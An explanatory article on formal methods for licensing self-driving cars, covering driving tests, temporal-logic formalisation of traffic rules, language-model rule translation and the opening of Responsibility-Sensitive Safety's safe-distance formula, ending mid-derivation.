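# Formal driving tests for self-driving cars: specifying competent driving, proving it, monitoring it and withdrawing the licence

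## What does a driving test check, and what does it take for granted?

A driving licence is a state's permission to drive on public roads. People earn it by passing a test and can lose it by breaking traffic law. Self-driving cars have no equally settled arrangement, but computer scientists have proposed parts of one based on mathematics. If these parts were combined, engineers would, roughly, express the requirements of competent driving as precise formulas, prove before the car enters service that its software satisfies them, and run a program that checks them again on every journey. The car's legal permission would depend on the results. The techniques come from formal methods, a branch of computer science that engineers already use on railway signalling and some aircraft software.

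The candidate in such a test would be the automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that do the whole driving task in place of a human driver. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, a draft of that state's regulations, also includes both hardware and software in its definition. Makers design an ADS for certain roads, speeds, weather and other conditions, which together form its operational design domain (ODD). Inside the ADS, a component called the planner uses sensor data to choose the car's manoeuvre and path. Much of what people mean by good or bad driving, such as when to pull out and how much room to leave, depends on the planner.

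Someone still has to decide what good driving is. Fraade-Blanar, Favarò and colleagues (2025) point out in *Being good (at driving)* that researchers have been trying to define it for human drivers for over a century, and they find no framing that ties together the many existing principles and models. The ordinary driving test serves as a working definition that is short, cheap to apply and definite enough to fail people.

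### The British practical test

In Britain, the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) runs the driving test and publishes its instructions to examiners. The government's page for candidates, *What happens during the test*, lists five parts: an eyesight check, two vehicle safety questions, general driving, a reversing exercise and independent driving. The test begins with the candidate reading a number plate from 20 metres away, and anyone who cannot do so fails immediately. The drive takes about 40 minutes. For the reversing exercise, the examiner picks one manoeuvre: parallel parking, parking in a bay, or pulling up on the right-hand side of the road and reversing about two car lengths. During independent driving, the candidate follows a sat nav or traffic signs, usually for about 20 minutes, and is not marked down for taking a wrong turning.

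DVSA changed the balance of tasks in the driving test on 24 November 2025, after a trial at 20 test centres. Its *Making adjustments to the driving test* (2025) explains that examiners now ask for three stops instead of four, order an emergency stop in one test in seven instead of one in three, and may let independent driving fill the entire test. They use the time saved for more driving on faster and riskier roads, where the local geography allows.

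Marking starts from a "defined outcome", a description of what a safe and competent driver would do at that point in the drive. Examiners treat any departure from it as a possible fault, and DVSA's *11. Guide to assessment and marking* grades the fault by the size of the departure and the circumstances. Examiners do not record trivial slips. A driving fault, or "minor", falls short of the standard without compromising safety. A serious fault is potentially dangerous or breaks the law, and a dangerous fault puts the examiner, the candidate, the public or property in actual danger. According to *Driving test faults and your result*, a candidate can pass with up to 15 driving faults but no serious or dangerous ones.

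A learner pulling out of a side road commits a driving fault if she looks but misjudges an approaching car, which has to slow down a little. If she does not look properly, the fault is serious, apparently even when nobody is coming. If she misjudges so badly that the examiner has to act to avoid a collision, the fault is dangerous. A recording of both cars' positions and speeds would do much to establish whether the other car had to slow down, but it would not show whether the learner had looked.

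Examiners still use a lot of judgement in marking. Before recording a small slip, they ask whether they could justify failing the candidate for it if it were the candidate's sixteenth. They can treat a minor fault as serious if the candidate keeps repeating it, for example by habitually neglecting the mirrors. Excessive caution can also be a serious fault, and DVSA gives the example of stopping and waiting when it is safe and reasonable to proceed.

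### Why forty minutes is enough for a person

A forty-minute test is a tiny, non-random sample of the driving a person will do in their lifetime. The test never uses motorways, and examiners avoid road works that they know would cause a delay. DVSA's *1. Car driving test* requires overtaking and level crossings only "where the opportunity arises". A learner can pass without overtaking anyone or braking hard, and can legally drive on a motorway the same day.

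This works tolerably well because the examiner already knows a great deal about the candidate before the test starts. In most American states, a driver must pass a test and be at least 16 to get a licence, so a 12-year-old with flawless technique cannot get one. In *Using a Driving Test as a Safety Metric* (2020), Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in the safety of automated vehicles, argues that being a 16-year-old human stands in for abilities that no examiner checks, such as growing more cautious when a situation turns unpredictable, reasoning about consequences and improvising when something strange happens. Road tests also leave out burst tyres and failed brakes, because examiners trust a reasonably mature person to cope somehow. Srikanth Saripalli, who develops automated shuttles, argues in *Self-driving cars could have to pass a driving test* that the machine's test should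 be stricter, because people have instincts, reflexes and a wish to stay alive, and an examiner cannot rely on software to have them.

Other researchers have supported the idea of a test. Michael Sivak and Brandon Schoettle, in the University of Michigan's *Driver's licenses for self-driving cars?*, observed that most licensing tests cover vision, knowledge of the rules and the physical skill of driving. They wanted self-driving cars to pass a test too, partly because manufacturers use different sensors, maps and software, so their cars will perform differently on the road. Henry Liu, also of Michigan, called for a basic competency test in an interview with Fortune (2024). He said companies ready for large-scale deployment should find it easy, but conceded that no test could prevent every crash.

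Koopman agrees that a car that cannot pass a driving test has a problem, and he wants a road test to be part of the approval, but he denies that passing is enough. A test for software could last longer than 40 minutes, since one examination might cover thousands of identical cars. His objection would still apply, because complex software meets more situations than any set of tests can include. He therefore also asks for evidence about how engineers designed and built the system.

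### Nevada, 2012

On 1 May 2012, Nevada gave a self-driving car something close to a learner's test. Officials from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles rode through Las Vegas in a Toyota Prius fitted with Google's software. For each kind of situation, they noted whether the car had driven itself, needed some help or handed over control completely. *How Google's Autonomous Car Passed the First U.S. State Self-Driving Test* reconstructs the drive from the examiners' log and emails, which its author, Mark Harris, obtained under freedom of information law.

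The Prius did well in ordinary traffic. It stopped for pedestrians, merged onto a freeway and backed off when a bicycle weaved in front of it. One examiner thought it was perhaps too cautious at some lights. Then it reached a partly blocked road at a construction site, switched back and forth between automatic and manual modes, and braked to a halt. The Google engineer in the driver's seat had to take over. Google's staff took control twice during the 22-kilometre drive. The log also records help with some turns, but not the circumstances.

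Google had mapped the area beforehand and chosen the route, with the department's agreement. The drive included no roundabouts, railway crossings, unpaved roads or school zones. Google had told the department that its cars did not operate in snow, ice or dense fog, all of which were unlikely in Las Vegas in May. The state had Google's written assurances about rain and roundabouts. Bruce Breslow, then head of the department, told colleagues that they could not fail an applicant over a skill that the applicant had said the car did not yet have.

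Breslow's reasoning is sound but incomplete. If an ODD excludes roundabouts, the test doesn't need to cover them, but the permission has to exclude them too, and somebody has to make sure that the car stays away from them. The interventions are harder to excuse, since a British learner whose examiner twice had to take the controls would very probably fail. In Nevada's defence, Google's licence covered only further testing.

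### Deriving requirements from the human licence

*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, by Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), offers a more systematic way to adapt the human test to machines. They note that when a person operates a machine, the requirements hardly describe what the person must do, because everyone assumes that a trained driver or pilot will behave professionally. Once software takes over, someone has to write down the behaviour that was assumed. Fisher and colleagues suggest looking at how the state licenses the people who do the job now and working through four matters: what licensing assesses, what it assumes without stating, what the law demands and when one may depart from it, and how the controls presuppose a human operator.

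Most of their detailed examples are about aircraft, but the steps also apply to the right turn, one item in the British driving test. British traffic keeps left, so a car turning right has to cross the path of oncoming vehicles.

Fisher and colleagues recommend testing a self-driving car's physical skills in simulation and by testing components separately. A written exam is a poor test of the car's knowledge, because software can memorise every answer without being able to apply any of them. They would instead run the software through scenarios that require the knowledge, or prove that it always behaves accordingly. For the right turn, the British marking guide supplies much of what the test should check. The car should position itself towards the centre of the road, avoid cutting the corner, and not make other vehicles stop, slow down or swerve to let it finish.

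That last expectation is already close to mathematics. Suppose an oncoming car is *d* metres from the point where the two paths cross and travels at *v* metres per second. Suppose also that the ego vehicle, as engineers call the car whose behaviour they are checking, needs *T* seconds to clear that point. If the oncoming car keeps its speed, it arrives after *d/v* seconds, so the ego vehicle may start only if

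*d/v > T + m*,

where *m* is a safety margin. At 30 miles per hour, or 13.4 metres per second, and with a turn that takes four seconds, the oncoming car must be more than 54 metres away before one adds any margin at all. (The four seconds are only an illustration.)

A car that waited at the junction forever would satisfy this condition. The requirements must therefore also include the examiner's rule against undue hesitation, perhaps by setting a gap size above which the car must go. Fisher and colleagues describe the same problem in air traffic control, where a program could prevent all conflicts by grounding every aircraft.

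Licensing takes some human abilities and motives for granted. Pilots know without being tested that passengers need time to fasten seat belts. They recognise a bad noise even if they have never heard it before, and they do not want to crash. Similarly, nobody checks whether a learner turning right understands that a motorcycle still exists after it disappears behind a bus. The eyesight check also relies on such assumptions. A person who can read a number plate at 20 metres can almost certainly see an approaching car at 54 metres and recognise it as a car. Neither conclusion follows for a camera and software that can read number plates well. The ADS therefore needs explicit requirements to detect oncoming vehicles, including motorcycles, at the distance the turn demands, and to keep accounting for any that become hidden. A few concerns about human drivers, such as aggression or a big ego,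 do not apply to it.

**The law and its justified exceptions.** The requirements start with ordinary legal duties, such as obeying lights, road markings and a police officer whose signals override the lights. They also cover situations in which a good driver would break a rule. A driver turning right across traffic may realise halfway through that the oncoming car is much faster than it looked. Cutting the corner, normally a fault, may then be the quickest way out of its path. Fisher and colleagues want the developers to establish when such an exception applies, how the system would recognise the situation and what it should then do. They assign these decisions to a different layer of the software from routine rule-following. Some requirements can be dropped because of where the system operates. An autopilot that works only at cruising altitude needs no requirements about landing, and an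 ADS confined to motorways needs none about turning right across traffic.

**The human interface.** A learner must check the mirrors before signalling or changing direction. A car with cameras all round doesn't need to glance at a mirror, but it must still know what is behind it before slowing down. It also still needs indicators, because other drivers rely on them. Controls and instruments are also designed for an operator with common sense. In Fisher and colleagues' example, nobody wrote a requirement to keep checking that an aircraft has both wings, because a pilot would notice if one came off. Similarly, a driver who feels the engine losing power waits for a longer gap. The inequality above doesn't include this adjustment because *T* is based on normal acceleration, so the engineers would have to add it.

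Following the four steps uncovers requirements that copying the test sheet would miss, but it doesn't show when the list is complete. The step about assumptions is especially open-ended because common sense is hard to enumerate. Fisher and colleagues themselves warn that the things a system must never do are often so obvious to people that nobody has written them down.

### From a list of skills to a formal specification

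Test centres and the car industry have produced documents that lie between a mark sheet and a formula. They list "behavioural competencies", which are things an ADS must be able to do in traffic. Mcity (2020), a testing centre at the University of Michigan, gathered 50 driving scenarios for its behaviour competence test from lists that other organisations had published, and expected the number to grow. AVSC (2021), an industry group, set out a basic set of behaviours and showed how to derive measurements from them. It presents the results as an indication of safety and a starting point for further assessment, a modest claim that is probably right. According to its abstract, *Comprehensive Evaluation of Behavioral Competence of an Automated Vehicle* (2024) applied Mcity's "driver licensing test" in a simulator and combined it with a scoring system. In one scenario, an oncoming car turns left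 across the path of the car under test. This is equivalent to a right turn across oncoming traffic in Britain, with the car under test as the oncoming vehicle.

Somebody has to judge whether a car meets an entry such as "turns across traffic safely". A measurement such as the smallest gap between two cars requires less judgement, but somebody must still decide which gaps count, in which situations and for how long. A formal specification settles all of this by stating the requirement in a language with exact mathematical meaning, so that a computer can decide whether it holds. The inequality for the right turn would become part of such a specification once somebody had fixed how to measure *d*, *v* and *T*, what margin to use, and when the condition must be true.

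Engineers can then use the specification in two ways. In static checking, they analyse the software, or a model of it, without running it, and try to cover every behaviour the model allows. For the right turn, that could mean all combinations of distance and speed within the ODD, including ones that no test drive would produce. If the check fails, some methods return a counterexample, a step-by-step path to the violation. The conclusion depends on how accurate and complete the model is. If the model leaves out the motorcycle behind the bus, the check can't show how the car would respond to it.

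A runtime monitor is a program that checks the drive in progress against the specification. It works with the real car in real traffic, but it covers only the current journey and may report a violation only after it has happened, so Fisher and colleagues consider monitoring unsuitable for requirements that a system must never break. Monitoring resembles having an examiner in the passenger seat. Static checking has no counterpart in the human test, because nobody can inspect a learner's mind to find out how she would behave at every junction.

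## How is a traffic rule turned into a formula that a computer can check?

In German law, a stop sign means that the driver must stop and give way. Drivers can follow this rule as written, but a computer can check it only if we also specify how slow counts as stopped, how long the stop must last, how close to the junction it must happen, and how to establish all this from a map and sensor readings.

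In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2020), Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich describe four steps for turning traffic rules into formulas. They collect the legal sources, restate each rule precisely in ordinary language, define the basic statements it depends on, and combine these into a formula. They then run the formulas on recorded traffic to see whether the results are sensible, which also shows how well people drive.

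### From legal text to predicates

The statute alone is rarely enough to define a formula. For their motorway rules, Maierhofer and colleagues started from the German Road Traffic Regulation (StVO) and added the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic (a 1968 treaty on which many countries base their traffic law), court decisions, a legal commentary and advice from lawyers. They say traffic rules are vague because courts have to decide cases with little evidence of what happened. A self-driving car records the traffic around it, so this reason for vagueness is weaker.

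Some duties have no obvious holder when a car has no human driver. In Britain, for example, drivers must make sure that children in the car wear seat belts. McLachlan, Neil and colleagues (2021), in *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law*, note that legislators could require the car to check the belts or could pass the duty to an adult passenger. They add that rules for manufacturers tend to be precise, while rules for drivers use flexible terms such as "reasonable care". The rules for drivers are the ones that matter in a driving test, and their flexible terms make them harder to formalise.

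Restating a rule means replacing its flexible terms with precise ones. The Vienna Convention requires drivers to keep a "sufficient distance" from the vehicle in front. Rizaldi (2019), in *Formal specification, monitoring, and verification of autonomous vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, observes that most verification methods cannot use this phrase until someone supplies a number. One legal paragraph may also contain several rules. For example, a single paragraph of the StVO covers both following distance and braking without good reason. Maierhofer and colleagues keep the restated rules in ordinary language so that lawyers who don't read logic can check them.

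The next step is to define predicates, basic statements that are true or false at one moment. Checking "the car is in the left lane" requires a map. The Munich group's maps divide the road into short stretches of lane called lanelets, each with a left and a right edge, and a car is in a lanelet if the car's outline overlaps it. Other predicates require numerical thresholds. In the motorway rules, a car is in congestion if at least three vehicles ahead of it in its lane are moving at 10 km/h or less. German drivers may not normally pass traffic on its right, but when the left lane is slow they may do so at a slightly higher speed, which Maierhofer and colleagues take to mean less than 20 km/h faster. They list these figures as parameters that a user can change.

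### Adding time

Most traffic rules describe a sequence, such as stopping before entering a junction, which a predicate can't express because it describes a single instant. Temporal logics add operators for sequences; linear temporal logic (LTL) has "always", "eventually", "next" and "until". *Formal Methods to Comply with Rules of the Road in Autonomous Driving* (Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues, 2023) gives an example that uses "always" and "until": always, if a pedestrian is on the road, the car slows down until she reaches the pavement.

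LTL describes only the order of events and cannot express "within five seconds", so engineers who need durations use metric temporal logic (MTL), which adds time bounds to the operators. The versions that the Munich group uses also have operators that refer to the past. For example, "once" is true if a statement held at some earlier moment, and a bound can limit how long ago that moment may be.

If another car cuts in, a self-driving car suddenly has too little room in front of it through no fault of its own. Maierhofer and colleagues therefore apply the motorway rule on following distance only if no cut-in has begun in the previous three seconds, so the self-driving car has three seconds to drop back.

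Signal temporal logic (STL), which Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced in 2004, puts measured quantities such as speed directly into the formula. Mehdipour and colleagues found it to be the preferred logic for rules of the road. One of its main attractions is robustness, which MTL also has a version of. Robustness is a number that measures by how much a trace, the time-stamped record of a stretch of driving, satisfies the formula or, if the number is negative, violates it. If the rule is "always drive at 50 km/h or less", a car with a top speed of 48 on the trace scores 2, while a car that briefly reaches 53 scores −3, even if it stays under 50 the rest of the way.

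To calculate the robustness of a longer formula, a program starts with the measurements and works outwards:

| Expression | Meaning | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| *v* ≤ 0.1 | The speed is at most 0.1 m/s | 0.1 − *v* |
| not A | A is false | The robustness of A with its sign reversed |
| A and B | Both are true | The smaller of the two values |
| A or B | At least one is true | The larger of the two values |
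| A → B | If A is true, so is B | The larger of "not A" and B |
| always[0,1] A | A is true throughout the next second | The smallest value of A in that second |
| once A | A was true at some moment up to now | The largest value of A so far |

Some predicates, such as "the car is entering the junction", have no natural margin. A common convention gives them a huge positive value when true and a huge negative one when false, so that they switch parts of the formula on and off without affecting the final number.

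### The stop sign in full

Suppose that the restated rule is this: whenever the car enters the junction, it must earlier have stood at the line for at least one second. "Standing" means a speed of at most 0.1 m/s. "At the line" means that the front of the car is no more than one metre short of it, and the car enters the junction when its front crosses the line. In STL the rule becomes

always ( *enter* → once ( always[0,1] ( *at line* and *v* ≤ 0.1 ) ) ).

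The innermost bracket describes a car standing at the line at one instant. The "always[0,1]" in front of it requires this to hold for a full second, and "once" requires that second to have occurred at some point in the past. The arrow applies the requirement only when the car enters, and the outer "always" applies it to every entry in the trace. The one-second stop cannot continue after the entry, because a car that has crossed the line is no longer at it.

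Now take a car that rolls through at a steady 0.4 m/s. It needs two and a half seconds to cover the last metre, so it is at the line for long enough, but it is moving too fast. Throughout that metre, the speed condition has the value 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3, so the smallest value over any one-second stretch there is also −0.3. "Once" takes the highest value among all the stretches, which is still −0.3 because stretches further from the line, where "at line" is false, score far lower. At the moment of entry, the arrow passes on −0.3. At all other moments the rule requires nothing and the value is huge, so the outer "always" returns −0.3. The car broke the rule by going 0.3 m/s too fast. A car that stood still for two seconds would score 0.1.

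Robustness can be a misleading guide to how serious a fault is. Suppose a third car brakes to a complete halt, stands for half a second and pulls away, braking and accelerating at 2 m/s². Any full second must include some movement. The second with the highest robustness starts a quarter of a second before the car halts and ends a quarter of a second after it pulls away, and at both ends the car is moving at 0.5 m/s. The car's robustness is therefore 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4, which is worse than that of the car that never stopped. The formula measures the shortfall in metres per second, although this car's fault was that it stopped too briefly. Anyone who wanted to grade faults by robustness, as an examiner grades them by seriousness, would have to allow for this. Giving "at line" its own margin would cause a similar problem, because the calculation would then compare metres with metres per second.

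The Munich group's own version, in Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff's *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2022), has the same structure, with an exemption for junctions where traffic lights are working. It is in MTL, so it yields a verdict of true or false. The wording of the stop sign settles none of its numbers:

- **Speed.** Sensors seldom report exactly zero for a stationary car, so the threshold has to be a little higher. The group used 0.1 m/s in 2022 but 0.01 m/s in its motorway rules two years earlier. A car creeping at 0.05 m/s is standing under one definition and moving under the other.
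- **Duration.** The example above requires one second, and Maierhofer and colleagues require three. Under their rule, a driver who stops completely, looks both ways for two seconds and goes has committed a violation.
- **Place.** They count a car as being at the line if it is less than a metre away. Somebody also has to decide which part of the car to measure from and what to do where the paint has worn off. In practice the line is where the map puts it, so an error of half a metre in the map can change the verdict.

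### Overtaking, motorways and junctions

An earlier Munich project defined its terms more fully. *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL* (Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues, 2017) formalised three sentences of the StVO's paragraph on overtaking. Isabelle/HOL is a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of the mathematical proofs people write in it. Two of the paper's eight authors came from a robot-law research centre at the University of Würzburg.

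The first sentence forbids a driver who pulls out to endanger anyone following in the left lane. German courts accept that the following driver may have to slow down, provided that he can do so safely. Rizaldi and colleagues therefore translated "endangered" as a failure to keep a safe distance from the vehicle behind. They defined overtaking by four moments: the car touches the lane divider, is completely in the left lane, touches the divider again, and is completely back in its original lane. They proved that their program for finding these moments in a trace is correct, and Isabelle then generated working code from the definitions. In the demonstration, this code used a computer's ordinary rounded numbers, which the proofs did not cover. Rizaldi's later thesis dealt with rounding.

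Rizaldi and colleagues tried their formulas on a single simulated manoeuvre, in which a car travelling at 16.7 m/s overtook one travelling at 11.1 m/s. The car satisfied two of the rules but broke the third, the duty to return to the right lane "as soon as possible". The formula for this rule required the car to start merging if, and only if, it was safe to return. But a car starts merging at a single instant, while a safe gap lasts and grows as the faster car draws away, so hardly any real manoeuvre could satisfy the formula. When they dropped the "if" half, the car passed. The weaker formula forbids returning too early, but it also lets the car stay in the left lane indefinitely. They suggest using STL to allow a fixed time for the return, which someone would have to choose.

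In their 2020 motorway study, Maierhofer and colleagues covered more rules and applied their formulas to over 2,500 human-driven vehicles, mostly from highD, a collection of drone recordings of German motorways. Each recording lasted several seconds.

| Rule | Vehicles that kept it |
|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead | 62.92% |
| Keep within the speed limits | 77.92% |
| Do not brake abruptly without reason | 94.93% |
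| Do not drive faster than traffic to the left, with exceptions | 99.17% |
| Do not impede the traffic flow | 99.79% |
| Do not stop | 100% |
| Do not reverse or make a U-turn | 100% |
| Leave room for emergency vehicles in congestion | 100% |
| All of these rules | 36.56% |

The perfect scores show only that the formulas raised no false alarms, because no recorded car stopped, turned round or met a situation that called for an emergency lane. The low scores are more interesting because almost two thirds of the vehicles broke at least one rule within a few seconds, and the share would surely be higher over a whole journey. The figures also imply that fewer than 2% broke more than one rule, so the drivers who sped were mostly not the ones who tailgated. An ADS that satisfied every formula would drive noticeably differently from the traffic around it.

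The formulas may be part of the explanation. The speed rule, for instance, combines the posted limit with limits for the type of vehicle, for what the driver can see and for comfortable braking. The safe-distance rule depends on assumptions about braking and reaction time. A high violation rate can mean that people drive badly, that the formula is stricter than the law, or both, and the percentages alone are not enough to tell which.

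Junctions are harder than motorways and probably matter more. In 2019, priority mistakes accounted for 17.6% of car accidents in Germany, and turning, U-turns and entering traffic for another 18.9%, compared with 16.1% for keeping too small a distance. The intersection study covers stop signs, traffic lights, priority to the right, priority signs and left turns. To keep the task manageable, Maierhofer and colleagues made some large omissions for city driving. They left out pedestrians, cyclists, buses, trams and police officers' signals, and assumed that the ego vehicle has a clear view.

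They tested the rules on drone recordings of two German junctions with priority signs. Almost all vehicles gave way correctly, and about 90% kept the stop-sign rule. The 90% figure overstates how well drivers obeyed the stop sign, because a car that never passes one satisfies the rule automatically. Fewer than half of the recorded vehicles passed the sign, and about a tenth of all vehicles broke the rule, so more than one in five of those that passed the sign broke it. The usual fault was rolling through slowly, as in the worked example. Others stopped on the line or just beyond it. In a separate set of simulated junctions with traffic lights, about 18% of vehicles broke the traffic-light rule, mostly by stopping slightly too late.

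All of this concerns only small parts of German law. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) reported that no consistent set of machine-readable rules could be found for any operating domain. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) still described encoding an entire traffic code as arduous and noted that researchers often start with a subset.

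### Structured English and forecasts

Few lawyers or car engineers can read temporal logic, so Irvine, Bruto da Costa and colleagues at the University of Warwick propose an intermediate form in *Structured Natural Language for expressing Rules of the Road* (2023). Starting from the British Highway Code and the Vienna Convention, they write every rule as "IF a condition holds, you MUST do something, UNLESS an exception applies", using terms from standard vocabularies for road conditions and driving behaviour. They plan to add a second, symbolic level and software that translates rules into it.

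The format makes vague wording easier to spot. "Distance to the junction is sufficient" is a grammatical condition, but a program can't check it without further data. It can check "greater than 10 m" as written. An instruction to "be aware" of something is worse, because nobody can verify awareness from the outside. Irvine and colleagues mark such rules as unverifiable and leave writers to avoid them.

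A rule rewritten in structured form can still contain mistakes, and their own version of rule 236 has two. The original forbids fog lights unless visibility is seriously reduced. The structured version requires drivers to turn them on when there is fog and visibility is seriously reduced, which turns a permission into a duty. It also limits the ban to times when fog is present, so a driver who switches on fog lights on a clear night breaks the original rule but not the new one. In rule 162, on overtaking, "should make sure" becomes "MUST be sure". The Highway Code uses "should" for advice and "MUST" for legal requirements.

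In *MakSafe* (October 2026), a French group, Labzhaniia, Deantoni and colleagues, expresses rules as small programs that look ahead. Most earlier methods evaluate a trace at regular time steps, which can be slow and can miss what happens between the steps. MakSafe instead forecasts the scene from one action, such as a lane change, to the next, and gives a separate verdict for each choice open to the ego vehicle.

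In one example, a self-driving car is travelling at 5 m/s towards a fork. Another car is moving at 2 m/s in the right-hand branch, and a third is moving at 5 m/s in the left-hand branch. The rule requires any collision to be more than two seconds away if everyone moves as forecast. The gap is 5.5 metres in both branches. On the right, it shrinks by three metres every second, so the cars would touch after about 1.8 seconds and MakSafe reports a violation. On the left, the gap stays constant and MakSafe reports "safe". If the self-driving car slows to 2 m/s, it no longer reaches the fork within two seconds and the violation disappears. Each check took well under a tenth of a millisecond, even with 50 other vehicles, which is fast enough to use in a moving car.

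So far MakSafe has two rules, one for identifying the vehicles in front and one for the time to collision. Neither comes from a legal text, and Labzhaniia and colleagues have not tested them on recorded traffic. The verdicts depend heavily on the choice of rule. At 5 m/s, a gap of 5.5 metres is only 1.1 seconds of driving, so a rule requiring a two-second following gap would have rejected the left-hand branch too. The verdicts also depend on the forecast, which assumes that other vehicles keep a constant acceleration.

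### Translation by language models

Formalising rules by hand is slow and requires people who know both law and logic, so researchers have tried to give part of the work to large language models. An early attempt, *TR2MTL* (Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke, 2024), prompts a model to translate a traffic rule into MTL step by step, and a person checks the result. It reports high accuracy on a small collection of rules from various sources.

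Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (September 2026), in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, removed the person from the process. Their target is Prolog, a programming language in which a program consists of facts and if-then rules. A single prompt takes the model through four stages:

1. It identifies who is doing what, under which conditions, and whether the rule forbids, requires or permits it.
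2. It describes the traffic scene, including facts that the rule leaves unstated, such as that a solid white line may separate opposing lanes.
3. It turns the description into Prolog, using a supplied list of 60 predicates where possible.
4. It sets out the code together with the original rule and an explanation.

The test consisted of twenty rules that German courts had derived from one road marking, the solid white line. One of the more intricate rules allows a properly stowed load to stick out over the line if it would otherwise endanger traffic on the right and if oncoming traffic is not at risk. People judged whether each translation ran and matched the rule's meaning. The four-stage prompt got 15 of the 20 right. Direct translation, with 19 worked examples in the prompt, got 12. Translation from simplified, logic-like English got 11, so the simplification did not help.

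A lead of three rules out of twenty is suggestive at best. Compared with direct translation, the four-stage prompt gained four rules and lost one. Zin and colleagues also used only GPT-4.1, which is well behind current models, so 75% is a poor guide to what language models can do now. The kinds of error are more informative:

- **"And" for "or".** One rule concerns a lane for traffic going straight ahead or turning left. Direct translation produced a lane for traffic doing both.
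- **Lost causes.** If a lane is so narrow that overtaking would mean crossing the line, the driver must not begin to overtake. None of the three methods captured the link between the narrow lane and the ban.
- **Lost time.** Prolog has no built-in temporal operators. "Stop until the light turns green" tended to come out as a fixed prohibition with no end.
- **Missing numbers.** The model would write a predicate called "safe distance" without stating what distance is safe.

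The last of these is hardly a failure of the model, since the number isn't in the text and a translator that added one without being asked would be making law. The timing was lost largely because of the choice of Prolog, and a temporal logic would at least make it possible to express timing.

Newer models seem to do well on rules with a clear structure. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) reports good results, with only a few examples and no special training, for general engineering requirements in which the trigger, the response and the time span are easy to separate. On one requirement, though, several models repeatedly reversed the if-then.

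### Well formed and still wrong

A computer can easily check that a formula obeys the grammar of its logic, but checking that it has the right meaning is harder. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026) defines a translator's accuracy as the probability that its output is equivalent to the formula the user intended. This definition works for a robot's instructions because someone can write down the intended formula, but lawyers may disagree about what the formula for a traffic rule should be.

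If the arrow in the stop-sign formula were reversed, the formula would require the car to enter the junction whenever it had stood at the line for a second. A car that raced past the sign without stopping would satisfy this rule, while a car that stopped and waited for a gap would violate it. The reversed formula is still grammatical, uses the right predicates and looks much like the correct one.

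Even the correct-looking version has a flaw. "Once" reaches back to the start of the trace, and the formula doesn't require the car to have stopped at *this* line. If a trace includes two stop signs, a car that stops properly at the first can run the second without violating the formula. The formula of Maierhofer and colleagues has the same structure, but they assume that each scenario contains only one junction, so the flaw does no harm there. If an engineer copied it into a monitor for whole journeys, the monitor would stop enforcing stop signs after the car's first proper stop.

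Lawyers can catch some errors before anyone runs the formula by comparing the ordinary-language restatement of the rule with the statute. A lawyer reading the Warwick version of the fog-light rule would probably notice the new duty. Lawyers are less likely to notice a reversed arrow or an unlimited "once", because these appear only in the last step, when the restatement is turned into a formula. One remedy is to translate the finished formula back into English for them to check.

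Test cases check the finished formula. The engineer writes short traces, a lawyer decides which are lawful, and the program's results must match those decisions. For the stop sign, a trace of a car that never slows down exposes the reversed arrow, and one with two junctions exposes the unlimited "once". Maierhofer and colleagues built such scenarios by hand for all their intersection rules, because recorded and simulated traffic may never contain the relevant situation. In one scenario, a vehicle coming from the right fails to give way at a junction with priority signs, and the formula correctly detects the violation. Test cases find only the mistakes that someone thought to test for, so it helps to include at least one lawful and one unlawful trace for every condition in the rule.

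Recorded traffic includes cases that nobody thought of. When a large share of drivers violate a formula, someone should check the individual traces to see whether a court would also find that those drivers broke the rule. At the stop sign, it is fairly clear that a court would find against drivers who rolled through, but much less clear that it would find against a driver who stopped for two seconds instead of three.

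Wan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Consistency and Correctness Verification of Digital Traffic Rules*, criticise earlier formalisations, including those by Rizaldi, Esterle and Maierhofer, for lacking verification. That criticism is too harsh for the work as a whole, given the Isabelle proofs and the hand-made scenarios. But the proofs show only that a program matches its definitions, and the scenarios cover a limited number of situations. Whether the definitions match the law remains a legal judgement, and a court could disagree with it.

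## How is a safe distance defined in numbers?

A driving examiner judges by eye whether a learner leaves enough room behind the car in front, and the Vienna Convention requires only a "sufficient distance". The best-known attempt to define this distance in numbers is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formulas for safe distances and for what a car must do when its distance is no longer safe. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). Researchers still use and extend it, for example in *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026).

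The Mobileye researchers wanted rules that engineers could prove a planner obeys, partly because proving safety by counting crashes would be impractical. They put the risk of a fatal accident at about one in a million per hour of human driving, and thought that society would accept self-driving cars only if they were a thousand times safer. To show this from crash counts, a company would have to drive for a billion hours, or about 30 billion miles, and start again whenever it changed the planner.

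They started from the duty of care, a principle of tort law that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others, and turned it into five common-sense rules. A driver must not hit anyone from behind, cut in recklessly, or take the right of way unless others give it. A driver must also be careful where visibility is poor, and avoid an accident if they can do so without causing another.

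### The minimum gap

The first rule gives the formula that most people associate with RSS. Suppose two cars are driving in the same lane, the rear car at speed *v_r* and the front car at *v_f*. The gap must be large enough to avoid a collision if the front car brakes hard just as the rear car is speeding up.

1. The rear car takes *t* seconds to react. In that time it may accelerate at up to *a*, so it travels *v_r·t + a·t²/2* and reaches a speed of *v_r + a·t*.
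2. It then brakes at *b_min*, the gentlest braking that RSS permits in this situation. A car slowing steadily from speed *v* at rate *b* needs *v/b* seconds to stop and averages half its initial speed, so it travels *v²/(2b)*. For the rear car, that is *(v_r + a·t)²/(2·b_min)*.
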